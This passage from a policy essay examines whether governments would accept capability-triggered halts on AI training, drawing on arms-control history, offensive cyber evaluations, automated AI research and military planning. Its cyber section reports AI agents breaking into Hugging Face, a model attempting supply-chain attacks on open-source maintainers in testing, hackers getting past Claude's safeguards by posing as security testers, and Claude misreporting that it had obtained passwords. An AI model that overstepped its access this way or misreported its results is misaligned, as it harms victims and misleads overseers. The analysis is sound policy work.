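Bombing fits less well with the theory that military value decides whether limits on a weapon hold. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the law protected only undefended cities. Poland could do little in return. Germany held back against Britain for almost a year, until a navigational error led to reprisals. Scharre and Lamberth consider the bombing of cities largely ineffective, and they blame its spread on accident, anger and rules that allowed bombing in some places but not others.

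Before the war, however, airmen expected far more of bombing. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its physical effect. States had built up bomber fleets because of a value that turned out to be largely imaginary. They could easily make the same mistake with an AI model that hasn't been trained yet, because its abilities also have to be predicted.

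### Cheating, withdrawal and expiry

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most alarming precedent for an AI halt. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 while building a new generation of biological weapons, and its secret programme became massive and continued into the 1990s. This shows that signing a treaty is weak evidence of compliance when nobody can inspect. In 2001, according to Wan, Tefera and colleagues, major powers blocked a proposal to add verification. Scharre and Lamberth still rate the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That is defensible by their test, because most states did give up germ weapons. But an AI halt with two main parties would not survive a violation as large as the Soviet one.

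States can also leave an agreement openly, which is less dangerous than cheating because the other parties can see it. Under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, states destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. Russian forces used at least seven types of these mines in Ukraine in 2022, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Scharre and Lamberth cite. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave formal notice that they were leaving the treaty. Mines had seemed dispensable in the calm after the Cold War, but they became valuable again when an invasion seemed possible from a neighbour that had never given them up.

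New START was, on paper, among the best-verified agreements ever made, but it was badly weakened by the time it reached its end date. In early 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections, and Russia suspended its participation weeks later. When the treaty expired, Wan, Tefera and colleagues saw no successor in prospect. For the first time in decades, there is no formal framework for monitoring the two largest nuclear arsenals. Scharre and Lamberth had warned in 2022 that China's nuclear build-up could complicate further reductions. A halt on AI training with an end date would leave the parties in the same position unless they had already agreed what came next.

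### What states have accepted on military AI

The United States and China have recently declined to endorse even non-binding commitments on military AI. On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. States promised to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security". The text, REAIM (2026), begins with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and protecting civilians better. The list of endorsers in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45 countries but still did not include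 the United States or China.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side gains by continuing regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. That is consistent with a refusal based on military value, but there may be other reasons. The United States had endorsed a milder document at an earlier summit, and delegates in A Coruña said that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly.

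The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in November 2026 came closer to a real limit but met wider resistance. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules immediately. About 100 states supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties settled on two more years of work by a group of government experts. As News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

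Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement that everyone could accept, according to Guardian reporting relayed in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The same report lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. This looks more cooperative than its refusal in A Coruña, though a state commits itself to little by supporting a protocol whose contents are undecided. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. All six had endorsed the REAIM principles, so they appear to become reluctant when a rule might constrain a weapon they are developing.

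Wan, Tefera and colleagues suggest going around the consensus rule, as campaigners for a ban on cluster munitions did from 2007. A group of willing states agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society organisations. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China have not signed, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. A similar coalition might still stigmatise some autonomous weapons. It could do much less about AI training, because a weapons ban can usefully restrain the states that join even if others stay out, but a halt without the United States and China would leave out the countries most likely to train the first dangerous model.

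## The value of offensive cyber capability to governments

Cyber attack is the candidate trigger with the least uncertain military value, because governments already use AI models for it. It is also the closest to being reached. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI decided that one of its models had reached the highest cyber level in its own safety framework.

### What a state gains

Intruders get into a network through flaws, which are mistakes in software or in the way it was set up. The most valuable are those the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't had a chance to fix. Finding one can take a skilled person weeks or months, and a government's stock shrinks as companies update their products. A state that could run thousands of copies of a capable model could search far more code than any team it could hire.

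Governments would probably use offensive cyber capability mainly for spying. An intruder who stays hidden can read a rival's messages for years, at much less risk than an agent on the ground would face. Disruption is rarer but can destroy equipment as a bomb would. Around 2010, malicious software called Stuxnet, which outside experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. States also break into power and water systems in peacetime so that they can switch them off in a war. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar* reports concern in Washington that China may be months from having its own strong hacking models, and that these could greatly extend the kind of access its hackers gained in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns against American infrastructure.

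Great powers can already do all of this with human hackers, but skilled hackers are scarce. An agency that has to choose a few dozen networks to work on today might not have to choose at all with AI, which is close to a new capability. Military value is measured against the best substitute, so the human alternative might make a limit on AI hacking easier to accept than a limit on something with no alternative. The scarcity of hackers reduces that effect.

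### The skill that finds a flaw also repairs it

Attackers and defenders search for software flaws in the same way, but defenders report what they find to the software's maker so it can be fixed, while attackers keep it secret. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies debate whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use.

European defenders have begun to report finding software flaws with AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review of 27 software projects by two European Union cyber bodies, using several frontier models. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a widely used router system, and the maker's fixes stopped attacks that the team had already seen. OpenAI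 is describing its own product, and the 95% covers only the reports that maintainers assessed. Still, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also found a flaw in its own systems this way. In a two-week search, its staff and a range of models found a misconfiguration that let an attacker impersonate other users.

A ban on AI hacking ability would limit both spies and the people who protect hospitals and banks. A halt on further training would limit defenders less, because they could keep searching their systems for flaws with the models they already had. The danger is that a rival could keep training in secret. Its next model might find flaws that the older models miss, and the state that had stopped would learn of them when the rival used them to break in.

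Developers also can't easily leave out offensive cyber capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI considers this capability increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and in working without supervision. A government that wants better AI for its economy therefore also gets AI that is better at hacking, whether or not its military asked for it.

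### What the models can do

AISI builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and directs models to break into them. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack, from a first look around the network to complete control, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower involves industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest, took five months to build and secure and has no planted way in.

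| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
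| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic, the main American rival of OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model completed 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have raised an alarm, so AISI applied the result only to small, weakly defended systems.

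In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through a more secure network along routes that its builders had not put there, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December. This result makes it harder to argue that the alarm about Mythos was overdone. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects the arguments for that view, including that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168, over 15.4 hours. Even if a real operation cost a hundred times more, the expense would be negligible for an intelligence agency.

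The result has large caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the range had no human defenders, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also started both models further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI calls its findings a floor on what the models can do, which may be right, but the error made this test easier. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The magazine adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

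The trend probably matters more to a defence ministry than any one test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. The figures are less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six of the tasks tested take eight hours or more.

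### A threshold already crossed

OpenAI's safety framework defines a Critical level of cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, names Astra as the company's first model at that level. In tests led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

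Irregular, an outside laboratory, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, where Astra's success rate on the easy tasks was 63%, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and its predecessor solved 34, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true because "hardened" has no agreed meaning, and a halt under a treaty could depend on how that word is defined.

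OpenAI's conduct is the closest thing to a test of a cyber trigger. After its own agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run for longer while it tightened security. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It restricted who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and added safeguards, but it did not treat crossing the threshold as a reason to stop building more capable models.

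If two governments wrote OpenAI's definition into a treaty now, they would be agreeing to halt immediately. If they set a higher threshold, they would have to define it as the ability to attack a fully defended live network, an ability that is hard to test without carrying out such an attack.

### Evidence that governments want it

The evidence is richest for the United States, where officials talk to reporters. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said in August that the agency wanted access to every AI model. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) connects his statement to two presidential documents from June. An executive order told national security agencies to devise classified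 tests for hacking ability and invited companies to hand over qualifying models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, but it ruled out compulsory licensing. A separate directive told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their personnel quickly. The US government therefore has a capability threshold for hacking, and the agencies most likely to want a model look more closely at it once it reaches that threshold.

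How the NSA uses such models is less certain. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. According to Vanguardia, senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would struggle to find and repair flaws in the Pentagon's own systems, while other officials described tests of its ability to break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently retired official said that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

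That comment came during a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had tried to restrict how the armed forces used its models. In mid-July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to ignore the order for the time being. The United States had already suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic models in June 2026, much as its export rules bar foreigners from controlled weapons data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, found that the White House's restrictions that month also affected parts of the NSA. Officials were disputing who should hold the capability and on whose terms, and the retired official's remark suggests that they would have resisted a proposal to do without it.

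The armed forces are also building their own tools. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's general as saying that its agents help to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", and that a human checks all their work for now.

Evidence of China's demand comes mainly from attacks attributed to it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The hackers got past the model's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing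 defences, work that can look much like an attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence they could check.

Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has used all this to argue against slowing down. In June he said the biggest AI risk to America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he called the American lead the best defence and said that every AI-based attack came from foreign, mostly Chinese, models (Frudd, 2026). He saw no conflict between this position and the understanding that Trump and Xi had just reached to keep humans involved in major military operations. He could accept a limit on how armed forces use AI while rejecting one on how capable it becomes.

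His factual claim is wrong. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed ran on an American model, and so did the break-in at Hugging Face. His argument about defence is stronger, because a defender with weaker models than the attacker's will miss things. But many of the defenders' weaknesses have little to do with access to frontier models. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Haigh told organisations to cut unnecessary internet access, install fixes within hours and take unsupported systems offline. He acknowledged that this advice wasn't new. For organisations that haven't followed it, a better model would lengthen the list of repairs still to be made.

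### Earlier restraint in cyberspace

The United States and China have limited cyber operations before. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The United States had been preparing sanctions, which probably helped bring about the agreement.

The 2015 understanding between the US and Chinese presidents covered hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but not ordinary espionage. That summer the US government had disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that American spies would have done the same if they could. Neither side wanted to give up this kind of spying, so the presidents restricted hacking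 according to its purpose, which is hard to police. A break-in at an aircraft maker looks the same whether the stolen plans go to a rival manufacturer or to the air force.

China complied only partly with the agreement. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the fall began in 2014, before the agreement, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the military and American exposure of Chinese hackers had contributed to it. In late 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China was well outside the agreement, although the number of attacks had dropped. The Justice Department then charged two men with a long campaign of commercial theft and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security.

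In the same year as the Obama-Xi understanding, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. Like the Obama-Xi understanding, they do not prohibit ordinary spying. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms. That day hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms also leave room for states to prepare attacks, because hidden access to a power grid does no damage until someone uses it.

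A cyber trigger would require much more than either of these commitments. Both left intelligence agencies free to keep improving their tools, and states still only partly complied.

### Criminals and runaway systems

The two powers might arguably still accept something narrower. In 2017 hackers used a leaked attack method developed by the NSA to spread a program called WannaCry through some 150 countries. Washington and London blamed North Korea. Within days the program had harmed the United States, an ally and a rival, locking computers at the delivery company FedEx, in British hospitals, and in Chinese universities and petrol stations.

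AI could make such episodes more common. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, and notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a global agreement on AI. Neither Beijing nor Washington would welcome a model that attacks networks on its own initiative. Bessent told CNBC in May, at the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing, that the two countries would draw up a best-practice protocol to keep these models from non-state actors.

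Keeping the capability scarce suits states that already have it, and it doesn't require the United States or China to stop training. But scarcity gets harder to maintain each month, because outsiders can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and run them without the maker's safeguards. AISI says such models may have abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. A US-Chinese limit aimed at criminals would have to cover the companies that publish these models. In August the White House told developers that its testing programme would exclude open-weight models.

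## The value of automated AI research to governments

A defence ministry would value a model that does AI research because it speeds up the development of later models, even though it is not a weapon itself. If it brings the next generation forward by six months, the state that has it gets better hacking, intelligence analysis and weapons design, all six months earlier. The gain might also compound, and the end point would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement.

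### From faster research to military power

AI researchers write code, test ideas by training small models, and decide what to try next. Models now write code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Amdahl's law describes this pattern. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Even if AI did half the work instantly, the whole job would go only twice as fast. Experiments also limit the speedup, because they need time on chips that the company also wants for training its main models and serving its customers.

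A good research idea then has to wait until chips are available for a full training run. The resulting model will probably improve most on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming. It will probably improve less at judging whether a rival's military exercise hides an invasion, because a computer can't check that answer and there is little data on which past judgments were correct.

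Better models help weapons designers too, but somebody still has to build and test the weapon. Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude in August and September 2026 gives some evidence of this limit. According to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, collecting data takes up 28.6% of researchers' working time but only 11.5% of their sessions with Claude. Scientists used it mainly for analysing data and writing. Hacking largely avoids this bottleneck because the experiments happen on computers.

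Finally, to field the model, armed forces must get it onto classified networks, connect it to their own data and train people to use it. They also need a doctrine for how to fight with it, which can matter more than the equipment. In 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but Germany concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions linked by radio. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in frontier models would become military domination, and why people treat it as decisive when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. This is a fair challenge to the value of a lead of a few months, which could be over before most forces had adapted to the better model, but it is weaker if the lead keeps growing.

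### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best public evidence comes from an index Anthropic published in September of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Campbell (2026) also reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how fast the work goes.

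OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI measured this itself, against its own definition. It aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

The most important outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on an index of scores on many tests, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October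 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its staff heard that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet replace them, though they saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

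This evidence changes the assessment from earlier in the year, when Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He suspected that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Anthropic's Mythos model. METR had data that he lacked, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

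There are still good reasons for caution about the doubling. METR warned that its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR accepts no payment for its work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

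The largest estimate has the weakest support. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and its reliance on people's poor judgement of their own speed. Still, the polls and the doubling needn't conflict. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would go about twice as fast.

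### A threshold that no single model crossed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this capability. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own contribution plausibly explains the difference. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought its findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

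Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it changed its position, saying in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

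Both statements can be true, which should worry drafters of an AI treaty. A clause that says "once a model can double the pace of AI research" would not have taken effect in November, because Anthropic did not think any released model could do so. A clause about the pace of research itself might have taken effect, but foreign inspectors could have confirmed the acceleration only with the data METR saw. The case for an acceleration is much weaker with released models alone. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

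### Does the gain compound?

A doubling in speed could be a single step up, after which progress continues at the new pace, or it could be the start of something much faster. The usual economic model of research shows what the difference depends on. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the research effort. The growth rate of A is then

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β),

where c is a constant, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. As long as people do the research, R grows slowly. If AI does all of it, R rises in step with A, because better software can run more or cleverer researchers on the same chips. The growth rate becomes c · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, progress jumps and then slows down again.

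The formula leaves out the chips needed for experiments. A thousand AI researchers sharing a cluster that can run ten experiments at a time would mostly wait, unless they could compensate by choosing better experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using data from four AI laboratories for 2014 to 2024. They found that researchers could do so in one reasonable version of their model but not in another.

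METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September and later at 1.7 times, and METR then estimated it at 1.9 times. The increase is consistent with the early stage of compounding, but all three estimates fall within METR's margin of error.

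Part of the rise may have a less alarming explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can give the whole field a one-time speedup without AI doing any of the research. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 rise.

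Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, naively extending the trend implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends Anthropic's index and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolate from a short period at one company, and the last tasks to automate are likely to be the hardest. But a defence ministry that sees even a one-in-ten chance that they are right has a strong reason not to be the side that stops.

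### What governments say they want

Both the United States and China want AI to speed up research in general. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories to AI. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The department also maintains the country's nuclear warheads, so its civilian research could easily be put to military use.

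China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 and listed science and technology first among six areas for action. The council wants AI to speed up original discoveries and shorten the path from the laboratory to industry. China's wider policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology.

Neither plan limits the use of AI to improve AI, and officials in both countries have said much less about that than about science in general. Trump disagreed when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Rachel Steratore, a researcher at RAND, thinks now is the time to prepare for AI that builds its successor. RAND is a think tank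 that does much of its work for the US government.

The companies already treat the know-how as a strategic secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly on the grounds that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his full statement. Anyone with that roadmap could use it without taking a copy of the model. An intelligence agency would presumably want it at least as much as a commercial rival would.

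### What a short halt would cost

Suppose AI doubles the leading country's pace of research and does not yet speed up its rival's. Each month, the leader makes two months of progress at the old rate and the rival makes one. In a joint three-month halt, the leader gives up six months of progress and the rival gives up three. The halt also stops the gap from widening, so the rival has a reason to welcome it, provided the leader really stops. If the leader's pace keeps rising, it gives up more with each month of the halt, and more still if it stops alone.

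If research does not compound and both sides get similar help from AI, each gives up about as much in a joint halt, and the gap between them stays the same. Governments would then find it easier to accept automated research as the trigger for a halt, but they would also have less reason to adopt it, because the main argument for stopping there was the fear of a runaway process.

Amodei said his company, Anthropic, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The delay was in release, and competitors kept working throughout. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's view in June that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads.

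A national slowdown might set a country back less than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories, which it puts six to seven months behind, depend heavily on American ones, training on the outputs of their models and copying methods that others have already proved. If American companies used less computing power or did less automated research, the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because its followers would have less to copy. This argument gets weaker once Chinese laboratories can automate their own research, since they would then need fewer American ideas.

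In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes a speed limit instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is close to a capability trigger in domestic law, though he names no thresholds.

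Anthropic has started to apply a milder version of a capability-triggered halt to itself, with a 14-day wait, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check the dates, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. A rival government would raise both objections more forcefully.

A waiting period is much easier for a defence ministry to accept than a halt, because the ministry can use the new model for hacking or analysis from the first day and training of other models continues. The shorter the time between model generations, the more a wait slows development. If each generation takes six months, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by a third. If automated research cuts the cycle to one month, the same wait triples it, so the rule would slow the leader most in the conditions it was written for.

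## The value of strategic planning and intelligence analysis to governments

Every military headquarters does analysis and planning daily, unlike hacking and AI research, which are work for specialists. Staff officers read reports, work out what the enemy is doing, draft several possible plans (known as courses of action) and compare them for the commander. Computers have helped with this for decades. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, the American military used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool in the 1990s to plan logistics. Language models can do much more of this work because so much of it is reading and writing.

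### What commanders want from a model

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, so the most obvious use of AI models is to sift through that material. A model could pick out, overnight, the few messages in a month of intercepts that mention a particular bridge. Models could also help with planning. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of American commanders in Europe giving a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asking it for ways to deter an attack.

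Commanders also want to decide faster than the enemy, because a plan may no longer work if the enemy has moved by the time it is ready. But if both armies get faster, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to notice a mistake.

OpenAI, which sells its models to governments, published *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which describes what governments might gain from AI. The paper draws on interviews with senior figures in national security, most of them former American officials. It names three capabilities as among the most important to statecraft: faster scientific discovery, better planning against rivals, and situational awareness, which means perceiving and anticipating events. It also suggests that general models may change security more than narrow systems such as image recognition.

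AI might also be able to work out secrets from information that nobody protected. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now secures internet traffic, years before academics published it. A capable enough model might make such a discovery without stealing anything, or infer what a cabinet had discussed from how its members behave. Nobody knows yet how much AI could learn this way.

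They define a *planning horizon* as the number of decisions ahead that a planner can reliably judge the consequences. Some operations contain a trap, a move that looks good until several decisions later. Suppose an army abandons a port to lure its enemy into taking it and overstretching the enemy's own supply lines, and the harm shows only at the eighth decision. A staff that can see six or seven decisions ahead would take the port, but one that can see eight would not.

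The value of better planning may therefore come in jumps and depend on the gap between the two sides. A defence ministry considering a halt could not know whether the next model would add nothing or would let a rival set traps that the ministry's staff couldn't see. This probably overstates the case for real wars, where commanders often have incomplete information and depth of calculation matters less, but it still gives the trailing state a strong reason to fear a halt.

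### Maven and the strike on Minab

The American military's main AI tool for intelligence analysis and planning is the Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 as a joint project with Google to recognise objects in surveillance footage, and the data company Palantir later took it over. Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it also uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that Maven also picks the unit best placed to attack a target and generates courses of action.

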